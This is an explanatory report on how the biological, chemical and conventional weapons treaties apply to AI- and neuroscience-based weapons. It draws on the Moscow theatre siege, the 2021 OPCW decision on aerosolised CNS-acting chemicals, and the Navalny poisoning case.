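# Whether the conventional, chemical and biological weapons treaties cover weapons based on AI and neuroscience

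## What the three treaties ban and how they define it

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) opened for signature in 1972 and bans weapons made from disease-causing organisms or from toxins, which are poisons of natural origin or synthetic copies and variants of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) dates from 1993 and bans chemical weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980, limits the use in war of a few other weapons, including landmines and incendiary bombs. None of the three treaties mentions artificial intelligence (AI) or devices that connect to the brain. Whether they cover weapons that draw on AI or neuroscience therefore depends on how each treaty defines what it bans or restricts, and the treaties take different approaches to those definitions.

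The BTWC and the CWC ban substances based on what the holder intends to do with them, so the bans already cover substances that nobody has made yet. The CCW restricts only the weapons named in its protocols, so it does not cover a new kind of weapon until its members agree on a new protocol.

### Bans by purpose

Under Article I of the BTWC, each member undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes, other biological agents or toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The article does not list specific diseases or poisons. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test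 a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

Article I does not mention use, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed biological warfare. The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years to examine how the treaty is working, and the understandings they reach there supplement its fifteen articles, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). At the 2011 conference, they reaffirmed that any hostile use of an agent or toxin effectively violates Article I. They also declared that the article covers artificially created or altered agents and their components, whether the victims are people, animals or plants.

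The CWC is more detailed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements the treaty, gives its text in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. In Article I, members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do these things. This wording covers peacetime and civil war as well as war between states. Members must also destroy any chemical weapons they have.

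Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that, through its chemical action on life processes, can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or cause them "temporary incapacitation", regardless of its origin or how it is made. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. Munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals also count, as does equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions and devices. The definition applies to these things "together or separately", so a drum of nerve agent can be a chemical weapon even without a shell to deliver it.

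The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to use toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose: peaceful ends such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity, such as fuel; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Governments dispute the limits of the law enforcement exemption.

This way of drafting is called the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water and make plastics. It can also kill people who inhale it, which makes it a toxic chemical under Article II, and German troops released it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. The CWC does not forbid a water company from storing chlorine, because the purpose is peaceful and the quantity fits that purpose. If an army fills shells with the same chemical from the same supplier, both the shells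 and the chlorine are chemical weapons. The condition on types and quantities matters here because testing a chemical cannot reveal what its owner intends to do with it. A laboratory may plausibly keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but not tonnes of it.

Chlorine is also absent from the CWC's schedules. The purpose of these three lists of chemicals is verification, though readers new to the treaty often take them for the list of what it bans. Article II describes the scheduled chemicals as those "identified for the application of verification measures", and the plants that handle them must accept verification. Negotiators chose the entries for their toxicity, their history of use in chemical warfare and their commercial utility, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

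Other provisions also imply that the ban extends beyond the schedules. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment for making any chemical, scheduled or not, that could serve as a weapon and has no lawful use above one tonne a year. Article I forbids members to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, even though these are by definition chemicals outside the schedules whose irritant or disabling effects soon pass. When members changed Schedule 1 with effect from 7 June 2020, they changed what states must declare and open to inspectors, not which weapons were banned. *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends in science and technology* (2013), the Royal Society's summary of a seminar of scientists and diplomats at OPCW headquarters, describes the treaty as applying even to toxic chemicals that are not yet known.

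A ban this wide is hard to police, and inspections cover only part of what it prohibits. Some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals are subject to verification, but the seminar noted that the thresholds are several tonnes, which reflects the technology of the 1940s. A plant making a few kilograms of a potent new agent would fall below them. Below the thresholds, each government is responsible for making sure that people on its territory comply.

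### Restrictions by name

The CCW is a framework convention. Its main text covers when the rules apply, how states join and how they can add further rules. The rules on specific weapons are in five protocols, which UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* summarises. Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Amended Protocol II restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind. Protocol V, the newest, dates from 2003 and covers unexploded munitions left behind by war. For the most part, the protocols govern the use of a weapon, and in some cases its transfer. They do not contain the broad ban on development and stockpiling found in the BTWC and the CWC.

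The treaties also differ in the settings they cover. Article 1 of the CCW, as amended in 2001, applies the protocols to wars between states and to armed conflicts within a single state (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2005). It excludes "riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence" and similar disturbances. Police who used a restricted weapon against a demonstration in peacetime would therefore not breach the CCW, though they might break other laws. A protocol adopted after January 2002 may set a different scope, so the members could cover such uses of a new weapon.

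Members of the convention do not all accept the same rules, because Article 4 lets a state join by consenting to any two of the protocols. By July 2023, UNODA counted 126 members, of which 119 had accepted Protocol I and 97 had accepted Protocol V. A lawyer checking whether an army may use a weapon therefore has to look up which protocols its government has accepted.

The general purpose criterion, which the BTWC already contained, would not have worked in the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. It can separate lawful from unlawful poisons because states have renounced poison and disease as methods of warfare altogether, so a hostile purpose is enough to make a substance unlawful. A rifle also has a hostile purpose, but it is legal because states have not renounced bullets and explosives. A treaty on conventional weapons therefore has to specify which ones cause too much suffering or strike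 civilians and soldiers alike. An officer who reads Protocol I knows what it forbids without inquiring into anybody's intentions, but somebody has to identify each new weapon and persuade the other governments to act.

Under Article 8, any member may propose a protocol on a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the members, and at least eighteen of them, want a conference, the UN Secretary-General convenes one and invites all states. A protocol that the conference adopts enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and binds only those that consent. In practice, however, CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text even though it could let the others proceed and decline to join. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organisation's Verity Coyle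 blames years of stalemate over autonomous weapons largely on states that have used the consensus rule to block progress.

One argument for the CCW's consensus rule is that a protocol the major military powers had voted against would restrain few of the armies likely to field the weapon. The treaty's preamble stresses that the "militarily significant States" above all should join. But a treaty can keep such states as members without requiring consensus. When the CWC's members cannot agree on a matter of substance, the chairman of their conference defers the vote for 24 hours to seek agreement, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting generally suffices. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that members at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, gave a group of government experts two more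 years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it will be legally binding.

### What binds people, and what applies to every weapon

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The BTWC has 189 members by UNODA's count, and *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) puts OPCW membership at 193. Neither the BTWC nor the CWC by itself makes a chemist or a software company criminally liable; members have to do that through their own law. Under Article VII of the CWC, each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, back the prohibition with criminal penalties, and extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad. Article IV of the BTWC requires members to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent the development or possession of biological weapons, which leaves them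 more room to decide what is necessary. The CCW's framework text contains a milder duty to make the rules widely known and teach them to the armed forces. The treaties therefore restrict a firm that sells software for designing molecules only as far as national law implements them.

Some law applies to a weapon even if no treaty names it. The general laws of war, or international humanitarian law, require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. They also prohibit the use of weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering. The CCW leaves these rules in place. Article 2 rules out reading the convention so as to weaken other obligations, and under the preamble, people in cases that no agreement covers keep the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and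 "the dictates of public conscience". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that these rules already apply to autonomous weapons, for which no protocol exists. For most weapons, though, the general rules govern how a commander uses the weapon in a particular attack and do not prohibit building it.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies whatever the weapon is made of and whether or not it is already known, which makes it the closest equivalent for conventional weapons to the open-ended coverage of the CWC. Each state conducts its own reviews, and no outside body examines the results. Not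 every state conducts these reviews. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), CCW members declared that they were determined to urge and support reviews by states "which do not already do so".

### AI, neurotechnology and four questions

AI is software that performs tasks such as recognising images, making predictions or generating designs, mostly by learning patterns from large amounts of data. It can be used in weapons in two ways, which raise largely separate legal questions. Some AI systems propose new molecules or proteins, and a person with hostile intent could use them to look for harmful ones. A poison found this way is still a toxic chemical under Article II of the CWC, which applies regardless of a chemical's origin or method of production. Other AI systems run inside a weapon and select its targets. If the warhead is an ordinary explosive,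 the CWC and the BTWC don't apply, and only the CCW and the general laws of war remain. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Not all such weapons rely on AI, as Anews notes, so a rule about AI would cover different weapons from a rule about autonomy.

Neurotechnology means devices that record, stimulate or connect to the nervous system. A brain-computer interface, for instance, turns brain signals into commands for a machine or sends signals from a machine to the brain. Neuroscience also yields knowledge of the brain's chemistry. Crowley and Dando, who study chemical and biological arms control, describe large state-funded projects that are tracing the circuits behind behaviour and the role of bioregulators in them. Bioregulators are chemicals that the body makes to control its own functions, and they can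 do harm in the wrong dose. The legal difference between a device and a chemical is large even when they affect the victim in much the same way. A sprayed chemical that leaves people unconscious meets the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical because it causes temporary incapacitation through its chemical action on life processes. A beam or an implant that did the same by electrical means would not meet that definition, and no CCW protocol names such a device.

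How well the law governs any one of these weapons depends partly on whether a treaty's text covers it and what exemptions or ambiguities remain. Coverage under the BTWC and the CWC depends on whether the weapon works through an organism, a toxin or a toxic chemical, and on what its holder wants it for. The CCW covers a weapon if one of its protocols names it. The remaining exemptions and ambiguities include the CWC's clause on law enforcement and the line between defensive research and weapons work.

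OPCW inspectors check compliance with the CWC. The BTWC has no verification system, but a member that suspects another of cheating can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The CCW's framework text doesn't provide for inspectors either. Science review is the process by which members learn of scientific advances and decide what these mean for a treaty. The CWC requires its conference to follow developments in science and provides for a board of independent experts to advise it. CCW members committed in 2016 to keeping new weapons under review, but Anews reports that procedural disagreements at their November 2026 conference prevented them from reviewing the convention's implementation at all.

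## The Moscow theatre siege and chemicals that act on the brain

The CWC's law enforcement exemption matters most for CNS-acting chemicals, which sedate, disorient or incapacitate people by acting on the central nervous system. In the best-known case, in Moscow in October 2002, Russian security forces ended a mass hostage-taking by filling a theatre with an aerosol (a mist of fine particles or droplets) that made people lose consciousness. More than 120 hostages died. Russia had joined the CWC five years earlier, and the treaty's members have argued since the siege about whether it allows police to use such chemicals this way.

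### The siege and the judgment

On 23 October 2002, more than forty armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre. They held over nine hundred people there for three days, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a judgment on complaints by survivors and relatives of the dead. The hostage-takers rigged the building with explosives, placed eighteen suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya.

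Early on 26 October, security forces pumped the aerosol into the auditorium through the ventilation system. A few minutes later, when the people controlling the explosives had passed out, a special squad stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers while they were unconscious. No bomb went off, and the operation freed more than 730 hostages. By the end of the year, investigators had counted 129 dead hostages, three of them with gunshot wounds. Other official totals differ by a few, apparently because Russian agencies counted differently and hospitals and morgues kept incomplete records.

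The survivors and relatives told the court that rescuers had piled unconscious people on the ground in near-freezing weather, some on their backs, where they choked. City buses then carried hostages to hospitals whose staff did not know what the gas was. The government said the evacuation was quick and well organised. It said that officers of the special squad injected some hostages with naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, inside the building and that the others received it after the evacuation.

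Russia acknowledged that the aerosol contained compounds related to the opioid fentanyl but refused to give its exact composition, according to KSL's *Lethal chemical now used as a drug haunts theater hostages*. British government scientists later tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third. *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012) reports that they found two anaesthetics, carfentanil and remifentanil, on a shirt, and a breakdown product in the urine that probably came from carfentanil. They could not determine the proportions of the mixture, and samples from three people cannot rule out other ingredients. For the legal question, it is enough that the aerosol contained powerful opioids, which act on the brain.

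Official Russian experts found no "direct causal link" between the gas and the deaths, which they attributed largely to the hostages' illnesses and exhaustion. The European Court of Human Rights found it unthinkable that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died at almost the same moment from pre-existing conditions, when none had died of them during three days of captivity. It concluded that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths.

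The European Court of Human Rights then applied Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, and treated the decision to use the gas separately from the rescue. It found that using the gas did not breach Article 2, because the threat to the hostages was real and the gas made an explosion less likely and left the hostages a high chance of survival, provided that the rescue was efficient. It found that the rescue did breach Article 2, and the Global Health and Human Rights Database lists poor exchange of information between the services among the reasons. The court also found a procedural violation of Article 2, and its judgment became final in June 2012.

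The court's finding on the gas does not show that the CWC permits such chemicals, though a government that wants to keep them can cite it. The court was judging a single emergency under a human rights treaty, and it gave the authorities some latitude because they had to act fast. It did not decide whether the gas was a chemical weapon, and without the formula it could not establish whether the gas was a "conventional weapon" or which rules governed its use. The CWC bans a class of weapons in advance and does not weigh the benefits of each use, so an operation could satisfy the human rights test and still violate the CWC.

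### What police may do with a toxic chemical

The opioids used in the theatre were toxic chemicals under Article II of the CWC, because the definition includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation. Russia accepts that incapacitating chemicals are toxic chemicals in its paper for the OPCW's Executive Council, *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021).

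The exemption, in Article II(9)(d), covers "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Russia treated the siege as a crime. Prosecutors opened a case of terrorism and hostage-taking, and the government defended the operation before the European Court of Human Rights under its counter-terrorism law. If the storming had counted as combat in the Chechen war, the exemption would not have applied, because the CWC prohibits using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare.

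The dispute is over which toxic chemicals police may use under the condition on types and quantities. On one reading, they may use any that suit the task. On the other, they may use only riot control agents such as tear gas, or at least may not use anything as dangerous as an opioid aerosol.

The best argument for the permissive reading is the word "including". If law enforcement includes riot control, it must also cover other activities, and those may call for other chemicals. The drafters did not limit the exemption to riot control agents, though they could easily have done so, since they had defined the term two paragraphs earlier and used it in Article I.

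Russia goes further and, as Crowley and Dando report, holds that the CWC does not regulate the use of these weapons in law enforcement at all. Russia argued in its 2021 paper that no international treaty defines "law enforcement purposes", so each state may define them, and choose the means, as a "strictly internal affair". It also argued that nothing can replace a chemical that people inhale when police must stop terrorists at once.

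The siege gives the practical argument some support, since the bombs did not go off. The legal argument is weaker. The treaty leaves many words undefined, and the usual rule is to give them their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose. If each government could decide for itself what law enforcement allows, the condition on types and quantities would restrain nobody, even though the drafters applied it to every permitted purpose.

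On the strictest reading, riot control agents are the only toxic chemicals that police may use as weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this view, and Germany and Switzerland declared in 2013 that their own laws impose the same limit. The best support for this reading is Article III, which requires members to declare the riot control agents they hold but not other chemicals held for police use. The permissive reading would therefore require a government to tell the OPCW about its tear gas but let it keep a much more dangerous opioid aerosol for its police without telling anyone, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted.

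A more modest version of the restrictive reading relies on the condition about types and quantities. Under this version, "law enforcement" may be broader than riot control, but an opioid aerosol is the wrong type of chemical for any police purpose because nobody can control the dose. This argument depends on a scientific claim about dose control, which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had examined before the members voted on the question.

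The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012) concluded that it is not technically feasible to develop an absolutely safe combination of incapacitating agent and delivery system. People in any target group differ in size, health and age, so a dose that puts one person to sleep may kill another. Unconscious people can suffer secondary injuries, such as blocked airways, and they need medical care afterwards, which is hard to provide to hundreds of people at once. The report also noted that advances in anaesthetics, brain pharmacology and drug delivery were making it increasingly feasible to manipulate the nervous system precisely for treatment. An anaesthetist, however, treats one patient at a time and can watch that patient's breathing.

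All of these problems had arisen in Moscow. The Russian government told the European Court of Human Rights that it had set the dose for an "average person", because the theatre held both fit young fighters and hostages who were weak from hunger, ill, very old or very young. Some hostages stayed awake and walked out, while others died from the gas.

Supporters of these weapons can answer that no weapon is completely safe and that the alternative to gas may be gunfire or an explosion. The Royal Society's finding does not refute this, and an incapacitating gas could still sometimes save more people than it kills. But the finding undermines Russia's description of inhaled chemicals as a "reversible" way to neutralise people, and it makes it hard to treat such a chemical as a stronger kind of tear gas.

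Crowley and Dando write that the United States also studied these chemicals on and off from the 1970s to the early 2000s, for both police and military purposes, though they found no evidence that it developed or fielded a weapon. It renounced the whole category in 2013. In 2012, the Royal Society called on the British government to explain an apparent shift in how it interpreted the law enforcement clause, and urged CWC members to settle the status of incapacitating chemicals at their 2013 review conference.

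### The 2021 decision

Australia, Switzerland and the United States initiated the proposal that the members adopted, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). In a statement published by the OPCW (2021), the sponsors said they submitted a draft to the Executive Council in October 2019, after more than a decade of outreach and advocacy. The Council voted to recommend it in March 2021, and the full conference of members adopted it on 1 December.

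The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" as a permitted purpose under the CWC. The members gave reasons similar to the Royal Society's. They cited the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people respond differently and the effect has to be fast. The advisers had also found that these chemicals do not meet the definition of a riot control agent, since they act mainly on the central nervous system and usually do more than irritate the senses for a short time.

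The members thus chose the narrower restriction. They ruled out one way of delivering one class of chemical but did not limit police to riot control agents.

The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, Laos, Nicaragua, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. India, Pakistan, Indonesia and South Africa were among those that abstained. The decision needed a two-thirds majority and would have fallen one vote short if abstentions had been included in the total.

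The abstentions do not necessarily show support for the permissive reading. Several countries abstained from all the contested votes that week and gave the lack of consensus as their reason, according to *OPCW: 26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Quinn, 2021), a summary for the CWC Coalition, a network of civil society groups. Pakistan's ambassador argued that decisions without consensus would lead only to politicisation.

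Russia denied that the members had the power to do this by vote. In March, its ambassador to the OPCW, Shulgin (2021), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* that the understanding bypassed Article XV, the treaty's amendment procedure, which he said required full consensus. The United States had said that the proposal would create no new obligations because it only clarified what the CWC already prohibits. South Korea's delegate also told the conference that the decision created no obligations and expressed a common understanding.

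If the condition on types and quantities already excluded opioid aerosols, there was nothing to amend, and Article VIII lets the conference decide questions about the convention that the Council brings to it. But a later agreement on what a treaty means carries the most weight in international law when all the parties share it, and ten parties voted against this decision. The decision is good evidence of how most of the voting members read the CWC, but a much weaker basis for binding Russia to that reading.

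Russia also complained that nobody had defined a "CNS-acting chemical". It argued that any chemical affecting the body involves the central nervous system through the nerves, and that the term could cover medicines that patients inhale. After the vote, Shulgin told the news agency TASS that about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, medicine and other fields. The worry about medicines is misplaced, because the members noted that the decision does not address other permitted uses, which include medicine. A ban based on purpose also does not need a list of chemicals. The complaint is fairer for chemicals at the boundary with riot control agents, where states could disagree about whether a substance acts "primarily" on the brain.

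The decision covers only aerosols, so it does not settle whether police may deliver a drug by dart, by injection or in food. Some states have explored CNS-acting chemicals for use against individuals as well as crowds, according to a statement by non-governmental organisations that the OPCW (2021) published. Crowley and Dando warn that interrogators might one day use bioregulators or toxins to make prisoners compliant and trusting, which would not require an aerosol. The condition on types and quantities still applies in such cases, but the members have not agreed on what it rules out.

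The main sentence also refers to use and does not mention development, but the CWC forbids members to develop a toxic chemical for any purpose that it does not permit. If police may not use an opioid aerosol, nobody may develop one for them. The members also noted that munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing these chemicals would be chemical weapons. Prohibited development is hard to tell apart from legitimate research. Scientists may study how the lungs absorb a sedative in order to treat patients or protect soldiers, and the same results could help a weapons programme. Crowley and Dando cite reports of Russian research since 2002 on drugs with potential uses of this kind.

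The members also did not create any new inspection or penalty for a state that rejects the decision. The US government wrote in its *Condition 10(C) Report* that it had promoted the decision partly because it was concerned that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. Both countries voted against it, and Russia told TASS that it expected no "political and practical" consequences. A member that suspects another can demand an explanation under Article IX of the CWC, but the explanation may be unsatisfactory. In 2021, 45 countries used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the US report states that Russia did not answer in substance.

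### Riot control agents and the devices that spread them

The 2021 decision does not apply to tear gas, pepper spray and other riot control agents, which the CWC allows in policing but not as a method of warfare. The OPCW's scientific advisers reported in 2014 that only 17 of the 59 chemicals that members had declared as riot control agents met the treaty's definition. The Russian Federation cited this figure and proposed removing the other 42 from the list. It inferred that some of them were CNS-acting chemicals. If so, governments had been declaring as riot control agents some of the substances that the decision was meant to address.

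How safe a riot control agent is also depends on how much of it people breathe and whether they can get away. Crowley and Dando describe police causing serious injuries and deaths by using excessive amounts or firing the agents into confined spaces. A weapon's classification under the CWC can therefore change with the circumstances. Using a small canister to disperse a violent crowd in a street may be lawful, but a quantity of the same chemical far beyond what the task requires is not consistent with law enforcement, so Article II makes it a chemical weapon.

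Devices that spread these agents over wide areas or long distances make that line harder to draw. Crowley and Dando list water cannon, multi-barrel launchers, large-calibre projectiles, and systems mounted on drones and unmanned ground vehicles. As of 2023, when they wrote, some use had begun but nobody had documented widespread deployment. The 2021 statement by non-governmental organisations describes security forces firing salvoes of tear gas and stun grenades at peaceful protesters that May.

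A tear gas launcher does not count as a chemical weapon as long as its contents are for law enforcement and the quantity is appropriate. The treaty sets no limit on range, payload or number of barrels, so a government can describe almost any launcher as police equipment, even one better suited to an army. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in February 2023 that the devices "increasingly resemble military equipment" and that users could refill them with other agents, including CNS-acting chemicals. The 2021 decision would prohibit filling such a launcher with an opioid, but it would not prevent a police force from buying one for tear gas.

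The rule is simpler in war, where an army that uses CS, a common tear gas, as a method of warfare breaks Article I and cannot rely on the law enforcement exemption. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, in November 2025, the UK government said that Ukraine had reported more than 11,000 Russian uses of toxic chemicals since the 2022 invasion, and that the OPCW's staff had confirmed CS in samples from several incidents. Such laboratory results identify the chemical but not who used it, and the UK called for investigators to establish who was responsible. Russia denies responsibility and accuses Ukraine of the same thing in a letter to the United Nations (Russian Federation, 2024).

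### Proposals for closing the gaps

Before the 2021 vote, *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (2021), by Crowley and Dando with Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues, called on CWC members to adopt national moratoria on all weapons that use CNS-acting chemicals until the OPCW had determined how the treaty applies. The moratoria would cover development, manufacture, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. They would also apply to darts and injections, which the later decision does not cover. The US renunciation in 2013 shows that a government can take such a step alone, but the states that cause the most concern are the least likely to follow.

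The same report proposed that the members set up a process at the OPCW to determine which delivery devices for riot control agents the CWC prohibits, and to issue guidance on using the rest. This would replace each government's judgement with a shared standard. The members would also have to agree on technical limits, which would probably be difficult given the vote on CNS-acting chemicals. A standard adopted over the objections of several major powers would face the same challenge to its authority as the 2021 decision.

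In November 2025, Crowley and Dando published *Preventing Weaponization of CNS-acting Chemicals*. Espona (2026), reviewing the book in an Indian journal on chemical and biological weapons, explains that they propose a framework called Holistic Arms Control. Its main principle is that states and others should pursue several forms of regulation in parallel. The book covers the CWC, the BTWC, human rights law, the laws of war and the UN drug conventions. Crowley and Dando also give scientists and doctors a role through ethical codes, education and oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and hostile ends.

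The advantage of this approach is that work can continue elsewhere when the OPCW is deadlocked. The Strasbourg court, for example, examined the Russian operation to end the siege and found violations even though the CWC's members had not yet agreed on what their treaty allowed. The disadvantage is that each body of law covers only part of the problem. A human rights court usually hears a case after people have died, and the drug conventions were written to control narcotics and psychotropic substances, not police weapons.

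In 2021, Russia had itself cited the drug conventions as a reason for delay. It wanted the OPCW to agree on its responsibilities with the international drug-control bodies, draw up a list of chemicals and then amend the CWC. Under Crowley and Dando's framework, the OPCW could work with those bodies without waiting for an amendment.

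## Toxins and bioregulators, which two treaties cover

The opioids that Russian forces pumped into the Moscow theatre were synthetic drugs, and the dispute over them concerned the CWC. Toxins and bioregulators come from living things, so the BTWC applies to them too. Julian Perry Robinson, who studied chemical and biological weapons at the University of Sussex, argued in 2008 that this overlap could weaken control of toxins, because the people running each treaty could leave them to the people running the other.

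### From sleep research to a possible weapon

The body uses bioregulators to control sleep, mood, blood pressure and much else. Crowley and Dando describe them as de facto toxins when the body contains far too much of them. Chemists can synthesise many bioregulators and alter their structure to produce variants with markedly different effects.

Orexin, for example, is a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that helps to regulate sleep and waking. Two papers in 1998 led to its discovery, Dando writes in *Advances in Science and Technology*. Nobody knew then what caused narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. Researchers have since traced it to the loss of the brain cells that make orexin, cells that the patient's own immune system probably destroys. Because people who lack orexin struggle to stay awake, blocking it should help people who cannot sleep,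 and companies have brought an insomnia drug to market on this basis.

Knowing which signal keeps people awake is dual use because it could also help someone incapacitate soldiers or prisoners. Crowley and Dando list orexin among research topics with potential for misuse, but they do not report that anyone has made a weapon from it.

### What each treaty covers

If someone made orexin or an altered copy of it for use as a weapon, the CWC would apply, because the substance would be a toxic chemical whatever its origin. The BTWC would very probably apply too. Its first article covers toxins however they are made, and *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the lawyer Barry de Vries, notes that the treaty takes a broad approach and does not define "toxin" exactly. Neither treaty uses the word "bioregulator", so BTWC coverage depends on treating a harmful dose of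 a natural chemical as a toxin or another biological agent. Crowley and Dando say both treaties were meant to cover bioregulators and their synthetic analogues.

The two treaties overlap only partly. The insomnia drug is a manufactured chemical and not a copy of orexin, so if someone turned it into a weapon, the CWC would apply but the BTWC probably would not.

Pepper spray contains capsaicinoids, the irritants in chilli peppers, and Crowley and Dando write that using them in armed conflict would violate both treaties. But the CWC has an exemption for law enforcement, and the BTWC has no equivalent. A government that wanted a bioregulator for interrogations would therefore have to explain why interrogation is a peaceful purpose under the BTWC, even if it had shown that the CWC's exemption applied.

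Delivery has been one practical obstacle to such weapons, because the body breaks down many peptides quickly and a barrier between the blood and the brain keeps most of them out. Medical researchers are trying to overcome this with nanomaterials, particles thousands of times thinner than a hair. Participants at the Royal Society seminar in 2013 heard that hollow nanoparticles could improve inhaled medicines but could also hide a harmful molecule behind a harmless exterior. In *Dual-use nano-neurotechnology*, Nixdorff, Borisova and colleagues (2018) assessed this kind of targeted delivery to the brain as a dual-use concern for the following five to ten years. They also looked at nanomaterials that directly affect synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another.

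The treaties already cover a particle that carries a toxin, because the toxin is banned and the BTWC also prohibits means of delivery designed for hostile use. A particle that harms the brain by itself is a harder case. The CWC covers it if the harm comes from chemical action on life processes, but a government could argue that a particle that physically disrupts cells is not a toxic chemical.

### Perry Robinson's argument and the death of Navalny

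Perry Robinson accepted that weapons covered by two treaties ought to be well controlled. But in a passage that Crowley and Dando quote, he wrote that people implementing one treaty seemed to have used the overlap to give up responsibility for anything the other also covered. The overlap risked becoming "a gulf into which things disappear", and he thought this was happening to toxins.

The death of Alexei Navalny in a Russian prison in February 2024 tested this argument. Two years later, the British foreign ministry (FCDO) published the *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), which said that samples from Navalny contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. The five countries called poisoning the highly likely cause of death and accused Russia of breaking both treaties, but they reported the breach only to the head of the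 OPCW.

Russia denies the accusation. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called it unfounded and "purely provocative" in TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*. He also objected that the OPCW cannot discuss toxins because the BTWC governs them and the CWC does not, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026).

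The objection is weak, because the CWC defines toxic chemicals regardless of their origin and names two toxins in its schedules. If the members accepted it, they would create the gulf that Perry Robinson described by moving the case from the CWC, which has investigators, to the BTWC, which has none. Under the BTWC, the five governments could ask Russia for consultations, which are voluntary, or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A complaint would also have to include all possible evidence, which Russia would then see, as Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* points out.

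The five governments' behaviour counts against Perry Robinson's argument, because they used the overlap to choose the treaty with the stronger institution rather than to avoid responsibility. The Lieber Institute article argues that this choice made an international investigation more likely.

It may still achieve little. CWC members can demand an inspection on another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection would be unlikely to find anything useful in this case, because an ordinary laboratory had probably made the epibatidine and could easily have removed the traces. OPCW staff confirmed that a Novichok nerve agent was used on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and on Navalny in 2020, but did not formally find Russia in violation.

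The OPCW has since taken on more of the work on toxins. In October 2026 its staff proposed a network of laboratories to analyse biological toxins, which would help identify a toxin quickly after an attack, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The following month, the UK reported in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that the Executive Council had unanimously backed a decision to strengthen this capacity. Russia, which denies the OPCW's authority over toxins, was not part of that agreement because it lost its Council seat in 2023 and failed to regain it in 2024 and 2025.

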